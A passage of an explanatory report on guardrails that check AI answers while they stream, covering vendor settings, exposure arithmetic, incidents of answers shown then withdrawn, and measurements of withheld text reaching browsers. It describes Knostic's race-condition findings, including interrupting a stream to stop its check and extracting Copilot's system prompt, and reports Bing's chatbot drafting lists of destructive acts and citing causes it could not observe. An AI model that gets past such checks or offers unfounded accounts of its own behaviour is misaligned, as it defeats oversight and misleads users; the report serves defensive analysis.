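# Security Weaknesses of Guardrails That Check AI Answers While They Stream

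## How streamed answers are checked and who can capture them

Streaming guardrails are safety systems that check an AI model's answer while the user is receiving it. Many chat services built on large language models send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, and their operators usually run a separate check for content that company policy or the law forbids. The check works best on a finished answer, but services stream so that users don't have to wait for one. If an answer fails the check after part of it has been sent, the service can clear the user's screen, but anyone who saved the text still has it. Streaming also exposes some information to outsiders watching the network, because the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces depend partly on what the model wrote.

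### From the model to the screen

A language model writes in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It computes each token from the user's prompt and all the tokens it has already produced, so it has to write an answer in order. In *Whisper Leak*, a study of eavesdropping on AI chats, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) write that many applications avoid the delay of waiting for the full answer by streaming, which means sending tokens to the user singly or in small groups while the model is still writing. OpenAI sends a program the whole answer in one response by default, but developers can switch on streaming so that the program can display the opening while the model generates the rest. The model takes about as long to finish either way, but streaming lets the user start reading sooner.

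OpenAI's developer guide illustrates this with a joke: "Why don't scientists trust atoms? Because they make up everything!" The joke arrives in twelve pieces, beginning with "Why" and ending with the exclamation mark.

The joke passes through several systems before it reaches the reader. The model runs on the provider's server alongside the guardrail, a separate system that checks prompts or answers against a policy and can block them. The part of the guardrail that judges answers is the output classifier. The server sends text to the client, the browser or app on the user's device, which controls what appears on the screen. The client can hold text that the screen never shows or no longer shows.

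Providers also train their models to refuse forbidden requests, but this training fails often enough that Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, treat moderation outside the model as a necessary second layer. This moderation can check the prompt, the answer, or both. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, compared the three options on 1,250 hand-labelled conversations and a public collection of chat prompts. Checking only the answer gave users the most useful replies, probably because the trained model dealt safely with many prompts that an input filter would have blocked. Checking both the prompt and the answer let fewer harmful replies through. These results support checking answers, although Hu and colleagues note that doing so delays streaming.

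### Three orders of checking and sending

Suppose a service forbids puns. The first ten pieces of the joke about atoms contain no pun, but the eleventh, "everything", completes one. What the user ends up with depends on whether the service checks the text before or after sending it.

With **delayed release**, the service sends nothing until the whole answer has passed a check. Li and colleagues call this kind of check full detection. The user sees an empty window while the model writes all twelve pieces and the classifier checks them, and then gets a refusal. No forbidden text leaves the server. The wait hardly matters for a one-line joke, but it removes the benefit of streaming for an answer of several pages.

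A service can also **check and send piece by piece**. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes the strict version as a short loop. The service adds the next piece to the text so far, tests the combined text, and sends the piece only if the test passes. Otherwise, it ends the stream. A user of the pun-free service would receive only "Why don't scientists trust atoms? Because they make up".

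A guardrail can check pieces larger than a token. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of server-side buffering that collects tokens into sentences on the server and releases each sentence once the classifier has approved it. The model writes the next sentence during the check, so the display runs about one sentence behind. When the joke is checked by sentence, the user receives only the question. This takes two classifier calls, whereas checking every token to the end would take twelve.

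Checking each piece before releasing it does not guarantee a safe answer. Frost proves that his monitor withholds exactly the piece that completes a forbidden pattern, but the proof covers only fixed text patterns, not meaning. A classifier that judges meaning may miss a pun or recognise it a sentence late, and an answer can cause harm through a series of sentences that each look harmless. Unfinished text is also harder to judge. Even a simple search for the word "cat" can match at the end of one piece and turn out to be wrong when the next piece begins with "s", making the word "cats".

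**Asynchronous filtering** sends text immediately and checks it in parallel, so the reader doesn't wait for the check. Microsoft, announcing such an option for its cloud AI service, said it returns content immediately, without buffering it first. If the classifier flags the text after the twelfth piece, the client already has the complete pun. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls the interval before the safety decision an "exposure window".

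The amount of text that gets through in that window depends on how fast the check runs. Hu and colleagues timed calls to Microsoft's production text filter, which averaged between 1.07 and 2.22 seconds, including network time. A model that writes fifty tokens a second would produce roughly 50 to 110 more tokens in that time, and would finish the joke in a quarter of a second. A classifier running on the same machine as the model could well be faster, so these figures are only a rough guide to scale.

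The table shows what happens to the joke under each of the three arrangements if piece-by-piece checking works one sentence at a time and the classifier catches the pun.

| Moment | Delayed release: client holds | Check and send by sentence: client holds | Asynchronous filtering: client holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has just finished the question | Nothing | Nothing; the check is running | The question |
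| The model has written "Because they make up" | Nothing | The question | The question and "Because they make up" |
| The model has written "everything!" | Nothing | The question | The whole joke |
| The classifier objects to the pun | A refusal | The question and a refusal | The whole joke and an instruction to remove it |

How early a classifier can judge an answer is a separate design choice from whether the service waits for that judgment before sending text. Li and colleagues built a monitor that reads an answer as the model writes it and stops a harmful one midway, a method they call partial detection. Stopping early prevents the model from writing the rest of the answer, but the user has already received any tokens the service did not hold back. A service can also send everything immediately and run one check at the end, in which case the user receives a harmful answer in full before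 it is checked.

Hu and colleagues define harmful exposure as the share of conversations that end with the user being shown a harmful reply. This measure works when the guardrail checks a reply before it is displayed. When a reply is streamed, the client may receive all of it even if the screen ends up showing an error message. For streamed replies, exposure should therefore be measured as the amount of policy-breaking text that leaves the server before the guardrail stops it.

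### Why retraction recalls nothing

Retraction means removing text from the screen after the client has received it. The server sends another message, and the client responds by deleting the answer or replacing it with an error. The server itself cannot delete text from the user's device, so retraction works only if the client acts on that message.

Providers leave developers to discard text that was streamed before a refusal. In *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic warns that a refusal can arrive after partial output and tells developers to "discard it", though it still bills for the output already streamed. The sample response in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* contains both a refusal notice and the text sent before the classifier intervened. A program that ignores the notice keeps that text, and a person can save it with a screenshot. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship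 Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) found that consumer products also sent clients answers that were then replaced on screen with an error.

Frost defines what the guardrail protects as text not yet released to the client, so text that has already been released is outside its protection.

Software engineers will recognise two old faults here. One is the race condition, which MITRE's *CWE-362*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes as a timing window between processes that run at the same time. In its example, payments of 80 and 1 arrive together at a bank account holding 100. Both processes read the balance as 100, and the one handling the payment of 1 writes its result last, so the account ends with 99 instead of 19. In asynchronous filtering, the competing processes are delivery and checking, and delivery usually starts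 first. The comparison is loose because nothing overwrites the text, and because a bank can correct its ledger later, while no correction can take text away from someone who has copied it. The standard remedy of making one process wait for the other still applies, which for a streamed answer means holding the text until the check is done.

The other fault is enforcing a rule on a machine that the user controls. MITRE's *CWE-602* covers servers that rely on the client to protect them, and warns that an attacker can modify the client to remove the safeguard. MITRE advises repeating every client-side check on the server. Retraction shows that this isn't enough for streamed text, because the server already runs the check and reaches the right verdict but leaves the client to carry it out. The server would also have to finish the check before sending the text.

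MITRE says client-side checks have some use, such as giving honest users feedback. Retraction is also somewhat useful, because most people do not record their chats, and many will have taken in little of a disturbing answer that disappears after a second. But it does not stop someone who wants the text from capturing it.

### Who can capture the text, and who suffers

Three parties can capture text: the recipient, an observer on the network, and other people's code running on the user's device.

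The **recipient** is the person who asked the question, or the developer whose program asked it. The guardrail is supposed to withhold some text from the recipient, who also owns the receiving machine. A recipient may be seeking forbidden material or may simply use a client that saves everything it receives. Who a leak harms depends on the policy's purpose. If the answer would help someone hurt others, the victims are third parties. If it encourages self-harm, one of the four kinds of content that Hu and colleagues tested, the reader is at risk, and a brief display can do harm even if no one copies the text. The services that Ablove and colleagues studied filter political material because Chinese law requires it, so a leak there puts the provider in breach, while the reader may welcome it. In all these cases, the technical remedy is to stop the text before it leaves the server.

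A **network observer** sits between server and client and watches traffic without being able to decrypt it. McDonald and Bar Or consider an internet provider, a government agency, or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. The observer may infer what the conversation is about from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets, which form a side channel, but cannot read the withheld answer. This can seriously harm the user in a country where discussing certain subjects is dangerous. The leak occurs whether or not the answer breaks a policy, so even a perfect guardrail would not prevent it. The usual countermeasures are padding, which adds meaningless data to disguise the length of the text, and batching, which sends several tokens in one packet. Delayed release would also remove most of the pattern because the answer is sent all at once, but its total size would still be visible.

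**Third-party code** usually means a browser extension. It runs on the user's device, where the text is no longer encrypted, and may see whatever the page receives. In January, The Hacker News (2026) reported on two Chrome extensions that took complete conversations from ChatGPT and DeepSeek. TechSpot described an investigation by the security firm Koi into eight extensions that copied AI chats and had more than eight million installations in total. Seven had browser-store badges suggesting that they had passed a quality review. Daily Security Review's *PromptSnatcher Extensions Stole AI Chats From 90,000 Users* describes a smaller case from June 2026, in which two working ad blockers captured chats on eight AI services.

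The victims in these cases are users who did not know an extension was copying their conversations, and anyone whose affairs they discussed in the chat. Buffering on the server would keep blocked answers from the extension, but most of what it steals is ordinary conversation that guardrails have no reason to block. Padding does not help either, because the extension reads the text after decryption. Protection has to come from the browser stores that vet extensions and from the users and employers who decide which ones to install. An extension that someone installs deliberately to save every answer differs from these cases because the person capturing the text is also its recipient.

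## What providers' manuals say about text sent before it is checked

Several commercial guardrails let developers send text before checking it, and their manuals describe this option. Most of these products hold text back until they have checked it, unless the developer chooses faster delivery.

### Five products compared

Two of the products are filters inside cloud services that sell access to AI models. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI offers OpenAI's models. Two Microsoft manual pages, *Content filtering* from 2024 and the newer *Content streaming*, describe the two modes of its filter. Amazon Bedrock offers models from several companies, and *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes the modes of its filter.

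Developers add the other three to their own applications. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes the streaming settings of the company's NeMo Guardrails toolkit. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* compares the two modes of the Guardrails programming library. Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* describes a checking service and two ways to split a stream into segments for it to check.

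| Product and setting | What it holds | What goes out unchecked | Default? | Stated warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, default filter | Each chunk, until the filter passes it | Nothing | Yes | Text arrives in chunks, not token by token |
| Microsoft, asynchronous filter | Nothing | Every token | No | Users may see harmful text; the signal comes within about 1,000 characters |
| AWS, synchronous mode | One or more chunks, until the scan ends | Nothing | Yes | Some delay |
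| AWS, asynchronous mode | Nothing | Every chunk, until a scan finds a problem | No | Chunks may contain inappropriate text; no masking of sensitive information |
| NVIDIA, streaming off | The whole answer | Nothing | Yes | Delay, especially for long answers |
| NVIDIA, streaming on, send first | Nothing for checking | Each chunk of 200 tokens | Yes, once streaming is on | The user already has any text that the check blocks |
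| NVIDIA, streaming on, check first | Each chunk, until it passes | Nothing | No | The first words take longer to appear |
| OpenAI library, non-streaming | The whole answer | Nothing | Yes | Longer wait |
| OpenAI library, streaming | Nothing, once the prompt has passed | The answer, while checks run beside it | No | Violating text may appear briefly |
| Alibaba Cloud, segments by character count | N characters at a time | Nothing, if the application waits for each result | None given | Withdraw harmful text already on screen |
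| Alibaba Cloud, sliding window | X new characters, checked as part of the latest N | Nothing, if the application waits for each result | None given | Withdraw harmful text already on screen |

The table covers only some services. For example, it omits the streamed text checks that Google Cloud added to its Model Armor service in May 2026 as a preview feature, according to the *Model Armor release notes*.

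By default, Microsoft and Amazon check each piece of a streamed answer before sending it, so developers who send unchecked text through them have chosen to. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails makes it easier to do this by accident. Streaming is off by default, and a program that tries to stream checked answers gets an error. Once the developer turns streaming on, the toolkit sends each chunk before checking it unless the developer also changes a second setting. A developer who only wanted to fix the error may not notice that text is now sent before it is checked.

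NVIDIA describes the risk inconsistently. *Stream Smarter and Safer*, its blog post about the feature, says in one passage that checking chunk by chunk keeps partial answers from exposing unsafe content. In another passage, NVIDIA acknowledges that objectionable text might already have reached the user and says the calling program must handle it. The manual supports the second passage.

With OpenAI's library, a developer can either wait for every check to finish before releasing an answer or release the text while the checks run. OpenAI recommends the second, faster mode for low-risk applications that need quick replies. The library has no setting that checks each piece of a streamed answer before sending it.

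Under Alibaba's instructions, the guardrail should check each segment before the application displays it, but the application must also be ready to withdraw harmful text already on the screen. Alibaba doesn't explain why both are necessary. One likely reason is that a later segment can reveal a harmful meaning in text that seemed harmless when the guardrail checked it.

With Alibaba's first method and segments of 200 characters, the classifier sees each character once, and a forbidden sentence may be split across two segments. A sliding window partly avoids this but requires more checking. If the application sends the latest 200 characters after every 50 new ones, the classifier checks most characters four times, each time with different surrounding text. Alibaba also offers a faster service that takes less than 100 milliseconds per segment, but describes it as suitable for the first method.

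NVIDIA's toolkit carries 50 tokens over from one chunk to the next for the same reason. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers tokens 151 to 400. If a forbidden sentence runs from token 190 to token 210, the second check covers all of it. By then the client has tokens 190 to 200, even if the developer chose to check before sending, because the first chunk passed its check.

### Microsoft's limit of about 1,000 characters

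Of the five companies, only Microsoft gives a figure for how late a block can come. In asynchronous mode, it guarantees a signal within roughly 1,000 characters of the violating content, after which the stream stops. That is about 170 words of English, enough for a short set of instructions or most of a song. Microsoft doesn't specify whether it counts from the start or the end of the violation, which matters if the violation is several hundred characters long.

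In a sample from the manual, a user asks for the lyrics of a Beatles song, and the service sends the answer a word or less at a time, without any check results. Two annotations arrive afterwards, both covering offsets 65 to 1,056. The first marks the text as free of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The second marks it as protected material, and the stream ends.

The annotated range is 991 characters long. Offsets count from the start of the prompt, but the range probably begins where the answer does. In Microsoft's other sample, a harmless question about colour, the range starts at offset 44. The two starting points are 21 characters apart, which is about the difference in length between the two questions. The service annotates only text it has already sent, so the client had received nearly a thousand characters of the song before the filter flagged it.

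The sample came from an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, in November 2023, and a single example can't show how long the delay usually is. But Microsoft reprints it on the newer page and tells developers that late flagging is "working as designed". The company recommends the default filter for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests the asynchronous filter for internal programming tools and creative writing assistants.

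Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over what the models produce. The commitment may not cover text, such as song lyrics, that the filter identifies as protected only after delivery, so a customer who picks the faster mode may also take on legal risk.

Microsoft advises developers to remove flagged text from the screen, but readers may already have seen it. Azure often streams to the developer's own server, which then passes the text on to a reader, so text that a provider's manual describes as "sent" has not always been sent to a person. Because Microsoft's annotations show how far the filter has got, a developer could hold the text on that server until the filter had cleared it. This would bring back the delay that asynchronous mode removes.

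The 1,000-character guarantee also holds only if the filter is working. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering, and the developer has to look for an error notice to find out. Engineers call this failing open. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24 state that streaming output checks in a newer version of its checking engine now fail closed, so the toolkit stops the answer when a check breaks. Failing closed protects more, although in send-first mode the client has already received the chunk whose check broke.

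### From approved customers to all customers

Microsoft at first restricted access to asynchronous filtering. On 15 November 2023, Zarfati (2023) wrote in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* that the feature was coming soon to preview, but only for "approved, trusted customers" who applied for it and whose purpose fit an accepted category, such as summarisation, search, writing assistance or chat. Zarfati explained that access was restricted because harmful passages might get through before the filter's signal.

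The restriction lasted about six months. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* lists asynchronous filtering under May 2024 as available to all Azure OpenAI customers. The entry mentions improved speed but gives no reason for dropping the approval process. Microsoft's manual that autumn still described the feature as a public preview for customers approved to modify their filters, but the newer manual lists it as generally available to everyone.

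A developer still needs permission to edit filter policies, but the developer's own organisation can grant it. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, every customer can adjust how strict the filters are, and only turning them partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval. Customers can therefore choose asynchronous filtering without the Microsoft review it once required. The ordinary filter is still the default. A configuration template that Microsoft supplies to developers selects it and includes the asynchronous filter as an option. Microsoft's warning to customers has also changed little since 2023.

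### Why Bedrock cannot mask text it has already sent

A guardrail can mask sensitive details in an answer instead of blocking it. It replaces a telephone number, for example, with a placeholder and lets the rest through. AWS warns that Bedrock does not support masking sensitive information in asynchronous mode.

AWS gives no reason, but it is probably that the client already has the telephone number by the time the scan finds it. The guardrail can still block later chunks, which helps somewhat against a long passage of harmful advice but very little against a number that is already complete. A developer who switches modes to speed up a customer-service bot would lose this protection entirely, while a content filter would still work, but later. AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* also lists the same two modes for Bedrock's conversation interface.

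### How much text can get out

AWS, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Alibaba publish no limit like Microsoft's, but a developer can calculate one. If a service sends every character immediately, exposure is the number of characters sent since the violation began.

Three delays add to it. The classifier can't recognise a violation from its first letter, so it needs some amount of text, n characters, before there is anything to catch. It also runs only when a batch of b new characters has accumulated. In the worst case, a batch closes just before the violation becomes recognisable, and nearly a whole further batch goes out before the next check starts. That check, together with the order to stop, takes d seconds, while the model keeps writing at v characters a second. The upper bound on exposure, E, is therefore:

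E = n + b + v × d

In an example with invented numbers, the classifier needs 150 characters to recognise the violation, it runs every 200 characters, the model writes 300 characters a second, and checking and stopping take 0.7 seconds. Then E is 150 + 200 + 300 × 0.7, or 560 characters. If a batch closed exactly when the violation became recognisable, the system would send only 360 characters. If violations fell at random within a batch, the average would be about 460.

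A faster model can expose more text even if the guardrail stays the same. At 600 characters a second, the invented service could expose up to 770 characters.

The calculation holds only if checks keep pace with the model, and in the example they fall just short. A batch of 200 characters fills in two-thirds of a second, slightly less than the 0.7 seconds allowed for a check. If each check took the full 0.7 seconds and the service ran only one at a time, it would fall about 10 characters further behind with each batch. After 20 batches, the calculated limit would be 200 characters too low. Running checks in parallel solves this. Each check also has to include enough earlier text, because a classifier that receives only the latest batch may never get the necessary 150 characters together.

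Checking each batch before sending it removes two of the three terms, because waiting and checking no longer expose any text. The service withholds the batch in which the classifier detects the violation, so only the part of the violation in earlier batches can reach the user. That part is less than n, or fewer than 150 characters in the example.

NVIDIA's send-first mode falls between the two. NVIDIA's manual describes a sequence in which the toolkit sends a chunk, checks it, and moves on to the next only if it passes. The toolkit sends nothing more during the check, so the limit is n plus one chunk, without the v × d term. At roughly four characters per token, a chunk of 200 tokens is about 800 characters. If tokens keep flowing during the check, as the company's blog post suggests, the limit also includes v × d.

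Developers have a financial reason to make b larger. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks). AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* recommends 1,000 characters for coding assistants that need checks during streaming. A function of 5,000 characters then takes 5 checks instead of 100. AWS describes a team of 15 programmers whose sessions stall because the frequent checks exceed their quota. AWS meters guardrail use in units of 1,000 characters, so a check on a shorter piece still uses a full unit.

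In synchronous mode, the longer interval makes text arrive in larger chunks but doesn't let more text through during a check. If a developer used the same intervals for asynchronous checks and kept the other invented numbers unchanged, the limit would rise from 410 characters to 1,360.

For some coding work, AWS suggests skipping the checks during streaming and examining the finished code before the program saves it. This is reasonable if the danger is insecure code ending up in a product, since code does nothing until someone uses it. It would not suit a policy meant to stop the user from seeing the text.

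All of these limits depend on the classifier recognising the violation. If it never does, the formula gives no protection and the user receives the rest of the answer, even in check-first mode. How often this happens depends on the classifier's accuracy, which buffer size alone does not determine.

### What developers do with the settings

Manuals are good evidence of how a company intends its product to behave, but none of the five reports how often readers receive text that a filter later rejects. They also don't show which mode the developers of a particular chatbot have chosen, though a few public pages give examples of that choice.

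AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a toolkit that developers use to build AI applications, covers a complaint that text from Azure arrives slowly and in big chunks. It describes this as a Microsoft issue and includes a tip from users to switch to the asynchronous filter, but doesn't mention safety. Microsoft's default filter produces the big chunks because it holds text until it has passed. The page's own solution is safer because it only smooths the display so that words appear one by one, and a developer could use it with the default filter.

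Software between the application and the guardrail can also affect whether answers are checked before they are sent. Kong sells a gateway, a program that relays traffic between applications and AI models and can pass text to Amazon's guardrails for inspection. By default, Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* checks only prompts. An application that relied on this default for its safety checks would send every answer unchecked, even though Amazon's own default is to scan answers before sending them.

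In *feat*, contributor dlew (2026) proposed letting operators of LibreChat, an open-source chat program, choose between Bedrock's two modes. The maintainer liked the change and asked whether asynchronous mode could be the default, since it seemed better for most uses. dlew replied that asynchronous mode was "inherently less safe" because it could briefly let through content that the guardrail should have blocked, and argued that people should have to opt in to it. The maintainer answered "fair enough" and accepted the proposal with the safer mode as the default.

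## Reports of answers shown and then withdrawn

Months before Microsoft announced asynchronous filtering for developers, users were reporting answers that vanished from the screen. Most of what the public knows about retraction comes from such reports, which describe what people saw but not how the filter works.

### Bing, Claude 2 and Copilot

In February 2023, Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, with a small group of users that included the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot started at least three answers that then disappeared and were replaced by a stock apology. The first was a list of destructive acts, including hacking and spreading misinformation. The second, more extreme, mentioned a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes. The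 published transcript has only Roose's notes in place of the missing answers, but he had read enough of them to describe their contents to the newspaper's readers.

Soon after the first deletion, the chatbot wrote another list of destructive acts that again included hacking and misinformation. This list stayed on the screen, so the filter wasn't removing answers based on subject alone. When Roose asked why an answer had stopped, the chatbot said it felt uncomfortable, and later cited rules set by Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither reply is good evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation even when it can't observe a filter that runs outside it.

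Kevin Scott, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the company might experiment with shorter conversations. A spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that 90% of Bing chats had fewer than 15 messages. A day later, The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) reported a limit of five messages per session and 50 per day. Roose's first vanishing answer came in reply to the 21st message, so the limit would have ended that conversation before then. But Microsoft was trying to prevent the odd replies that long chats produced. A message limit doesn't change the order in which answers are sent and checked, so a slow filter can still be too late on the first answer.

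Retraction can also remove text that the user is entitled to see. In *LLM Flowbreaking*, a post on his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) recalls asking Anthropic's Claude 2 in 2023 to tidy up a podcast transcript. The text disappeared when the job was almost done because, as Willison understood it, the podcast's hosts had started talking about bomb threats. Willison had supplied the transcript himself, so the deletion wasted the work without keeping anything secret.

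404 Media's *Microsoft’s AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes* reports that a Reddit user asked Microsoft's Copilot about a slang word people use when they see a large bottom. Copilot wrote about 60 words correctly defining it, stopped mid-sentence, deleted everything and suggested a different topic.

### Knostic's two faults

In November 2024, the security startup Knostic presented retraction as a weakness attackers could use. Its researchers studied ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of Copilot, and reported two faults.

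The first, which Knostic called "Second Thoughts", is the behaviour that Roose and Willison had already seen. According to Knostic's account, relayed in *Race Condition Attacks against LLMs* (Schneier, 2024), both products sometimes began answering questions that their first guardrail should have stopped. After a few lines, they withdrew the text and showed an error or a milder answer. Designers can avoid this by finishing the check before sending the text.

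SiliconANGLE's *Knostic research unveils timing-based vulnerabilities in AI large language models* (2024) reported that Knostic's researchers obtained Copilot's system prompt, the standing instructions Microsoft gives the model before a user's first message.

The second fault was that interrupting an answer could also interrupt its check, leaving the user with whatever text had arrived, even if it broke the policy. This gives little advantage to someone who was already saving the text. It matters more for ordinary readers, because their only protection in such a system is retraction, which never happens in this case. The provider may also miss the violation if its records depend on the check finishing.

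To prevent this, a service should finish checking any text it has sent, even if the user cancels the answer or the connection drops. If the service releases only text that has already passed the check, an interruption leaves no unchecked text on the user's device.

The evidence is stronger for disappearing answers than for the fault with interrupted answers. Several people saw answers disappear independently of Knostic, and on more than one company's product. Schneier and Willison both pass on Knostic's description of the fault with interrupted answers, but neither mentions repeating the test. Neither they nor SiliconANGLE include a reply from Microsoft or OpenAI, or say whether the companies changed anything. The disclosure is now two years old, so it is a poor guide to how either product currently treats an interrupted answer.

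### DeepSeek's vanishing answers

Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, users noticed it deleting answers about Chinese politics. Tangermann collected several of their reports in *DeepSeek Starts to Explain Tiananmen Square Massacre*, written for the technology site Futurism. One user's screen recording shows the chatbot describing the famous photograph of a man in front of tanks, taken during the 1989 protests, before an error message replaces the text.

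The German broadcaster DW tested the chatbot more methodically. For *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, Jinhan Li (2025) asked it questions in Chinese and English. In Chinese, the chatbot mostly refused political questions or repeated the government's position. In English, it often wrote a long answer and then removed it. A 662-word answer on whether Taiwan is a sovereign state disappeared seconds after it was complete. A 677-word answer on the detention camps in Xinjiang disappeared after two seconds, and an 800-word history of Tibet disappeared just as quickly.

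Those two seconds began when the answer was finished, and a reader would already have been following it as it streamed. At fifty tokens a second, 677 words take about 18 seconds to write. Someone who reads four words a second would get through roughly 80 words before the deletion, while someone who copied the answer in time would have all 677. That is around 4,000 characters, four times the amount of text within which Microsoft promises developers a signal from its asynchronous filter. The comparison assumes that the answer contained material DeepSeek's filter would flag near the beginning, which is likely for an answer about the camps. Li ended the article with advice to English-speaking users: "save your answers fast, or they may vanish."

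DeepSeek's filter could also act in the middle of an answer. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI*, written after a food scandal in July 2025, describes a request for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. The names of several scientists appeared. Then the chatbot began to write the name of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the peace prize in 2010, and the whole list vanished. DeepSeek may have checked answers both during and after writing, or its filter may have recognised a banned name sooner than a banned argument, but an observer watching the screen can't tell which.

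The group asked the companies behind three Chinese chatbots about their moderation policies. DeepSeek and Baidu did not answer. Alibaba sent a general statement about building "governance capabilities".

The behaviour had not disappeared a year after the first reports. *When AI Censors Itself* (Ligot, 2026), a newspaper-style opinion column from January 2026, describes a recent experiment in which DeepSeek deleted its own text mid-sentence while summarising a document about a sensitive subject. This is one person's account of one deletion, and it does not show how the service behaves at the end of 2026.

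None of these reports can establish how often answers are withdrawn. Li comes closest, having asked five political questions about Taiwan in English and seen two answers deleted. But Li chose the questions because they were sensitive and gives only one result for each. Reporters Without Borders sent more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics and didn't count the deletions. People also rarely write about answers that weren't withdrawn.

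The amount of text varies just as widely, from the start of a list to an 800-word essay, and an average can't be calculated from cases that people picked because they were striking. The screen may also show less than the service sent, since a client can receive text that it never displays. Ablove and colleagues avoided this problem by examining what several Chinese services sent to the browser.

### A new kind of attack or an old mistake

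Knostic called its findings "flowbreaking" and proposed it as the third main type of attack on language models, after jailbreaking and prompt injection, which both work through language. In jailbreaking, a user words a request so that the model breaks its own rules. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. Flowbreaking, according to Knostic, targets the parts around the model and the order in which they act. Knostic's chief executive, Gadi Evron, told SiliconANGLE that AI applications "are more than just the model and the prompt".

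The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed that the weakness was in the surrounding code and expected researchers to find many more like it. His title calls the findings race condition attacks, a kind that programmers have known about for a long time. Willison doubted that they formed a completely new class. He thought that anyone who displays text to users should expect some users to defeat an attempt to take it back.

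Clive Robinson, a reader who commented on Schneier's post, traced the problem to mechanical calculators and washing-machine timers. Robinson argued that engineers design a sequence on the assumption that it will run to its end, and that problems arise when something stops it halfway. Robinson's remedy was to make the whole operation "atomic", which in programming means that it either happens completely or doesn't happen at all. A bank transfer works this way, because the bank must never take money from one account without adding it to the other. For a streamed answer, this would mean checking and releasing each piece as a single step.

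The sceptics have the stronger argument about the label. MITRE's catalogue already has entries for race conditions and for safeguards that depend on the client, which together cover the first fault well. The second fault, a safety check that stops when the job it is checking stops, would be familiar to anyone who has written code to handle cancelled requests.

Knostic also has a commercial interest in the new category. It sells access controls that limit what information each employee can get from a language model, and it benefits if customers see the software around the model as a separate danger that needs its own product. That is a reason to be wary of the category, but it doesn't undermine the observation that answers were being withdrawn, which others had already made.

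Knostic advised companies to test the guardrails, the web interface and the servers behind it together, which is sound advice whichever name is used. A tester who only tries different prompts and grades the final answer would record a successful block in all of these cases, because the final answer is an apology.

### How much harm a brief display does

Knostic treated text that appears and then vanishes as a security failure. Willison was more impressed by the attack than by the safeguard, and called retraction "more safety theatre than a serious mechanism" for preventing harm. Both hold that retraction doesn't keep text from someone who wants it, but they disagree about whether that matters.

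For several of these answers, the few seconds on screen hardly mattered. Anyone could look up the slang word that Copilot deleted, and Willison already had the podcast transcript. Li's deleted history of Tibet covered events that readers outside China can read about in libraries. If briefly showing such answers does no harm, deleting them has no benefit, and a provider could spare its users the annoyance by correcting the filter. DeepSeek is a special case because Chinese rules forbid the text even if it circulates widely elsewhere.

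The argument from availability fails for text that a reader couldn't get anywhere else. Copilot's system prompt is a mild example, since it may contain nothing dangerous. Workplace assistants raise a more serious problem because they can search an employer's emails and files. If an assistant shows an employee a colleague's salary and removes it two seconds later, the employee still knows it. Knostic's business is preventing such disclosures, which may explain why its researchers took retraction more seriously than Willison did.

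The accounts by Schneier, Willison and SiliconANGLE give no severity rating for Knostic's two faults. In June 2026, The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* described a related flaw in Copilot's workplace search. Part of an answer took effect before the service had made it safe, which could have exposed a user's emails and files. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although it scored 6.5 out of 10 on the industry's standard scale, which counts as medium. The company fixed it on its own servers and found no sign that anyone had misused it.

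Nothing was retracted in that case, and the user would have been the victim. But delivery also came before the safeguard, and the harm didn't depend on anyone reading the answer before it changed.

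## Measurements of withheld text reaching users' browsers

In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues measured how much text five Chinese chat services sent to users' devices, which can't be determined from press reports of vanishing answers. They found that blocked answers were still reaching the device, sometimes in full.

### Comparing the browser's copy with the screen

The five services were Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, all with web search switched on. The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 questions likely to trigger censorship, such as "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" They put each question in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and ran each of the resulting 240 queries five times on each service between 9 and 16 March, for a total of 6,000 tests.

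An automated browser typed each query into a new chat so that earlier questions couldn't affect the reply. It then saved the answer shown on the screen. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded what the server sent to that browser. The saved screens alone would have missed any text that appeared briefly before an error message replaced it. MITRE recommends testing for the same kind of fault by having an analyst record a live session.

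One of the questions was "Who is the leader of China?" Qwen's server sent the browser a complete two-sentence answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen ended up showing only a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content.

### What each service sent

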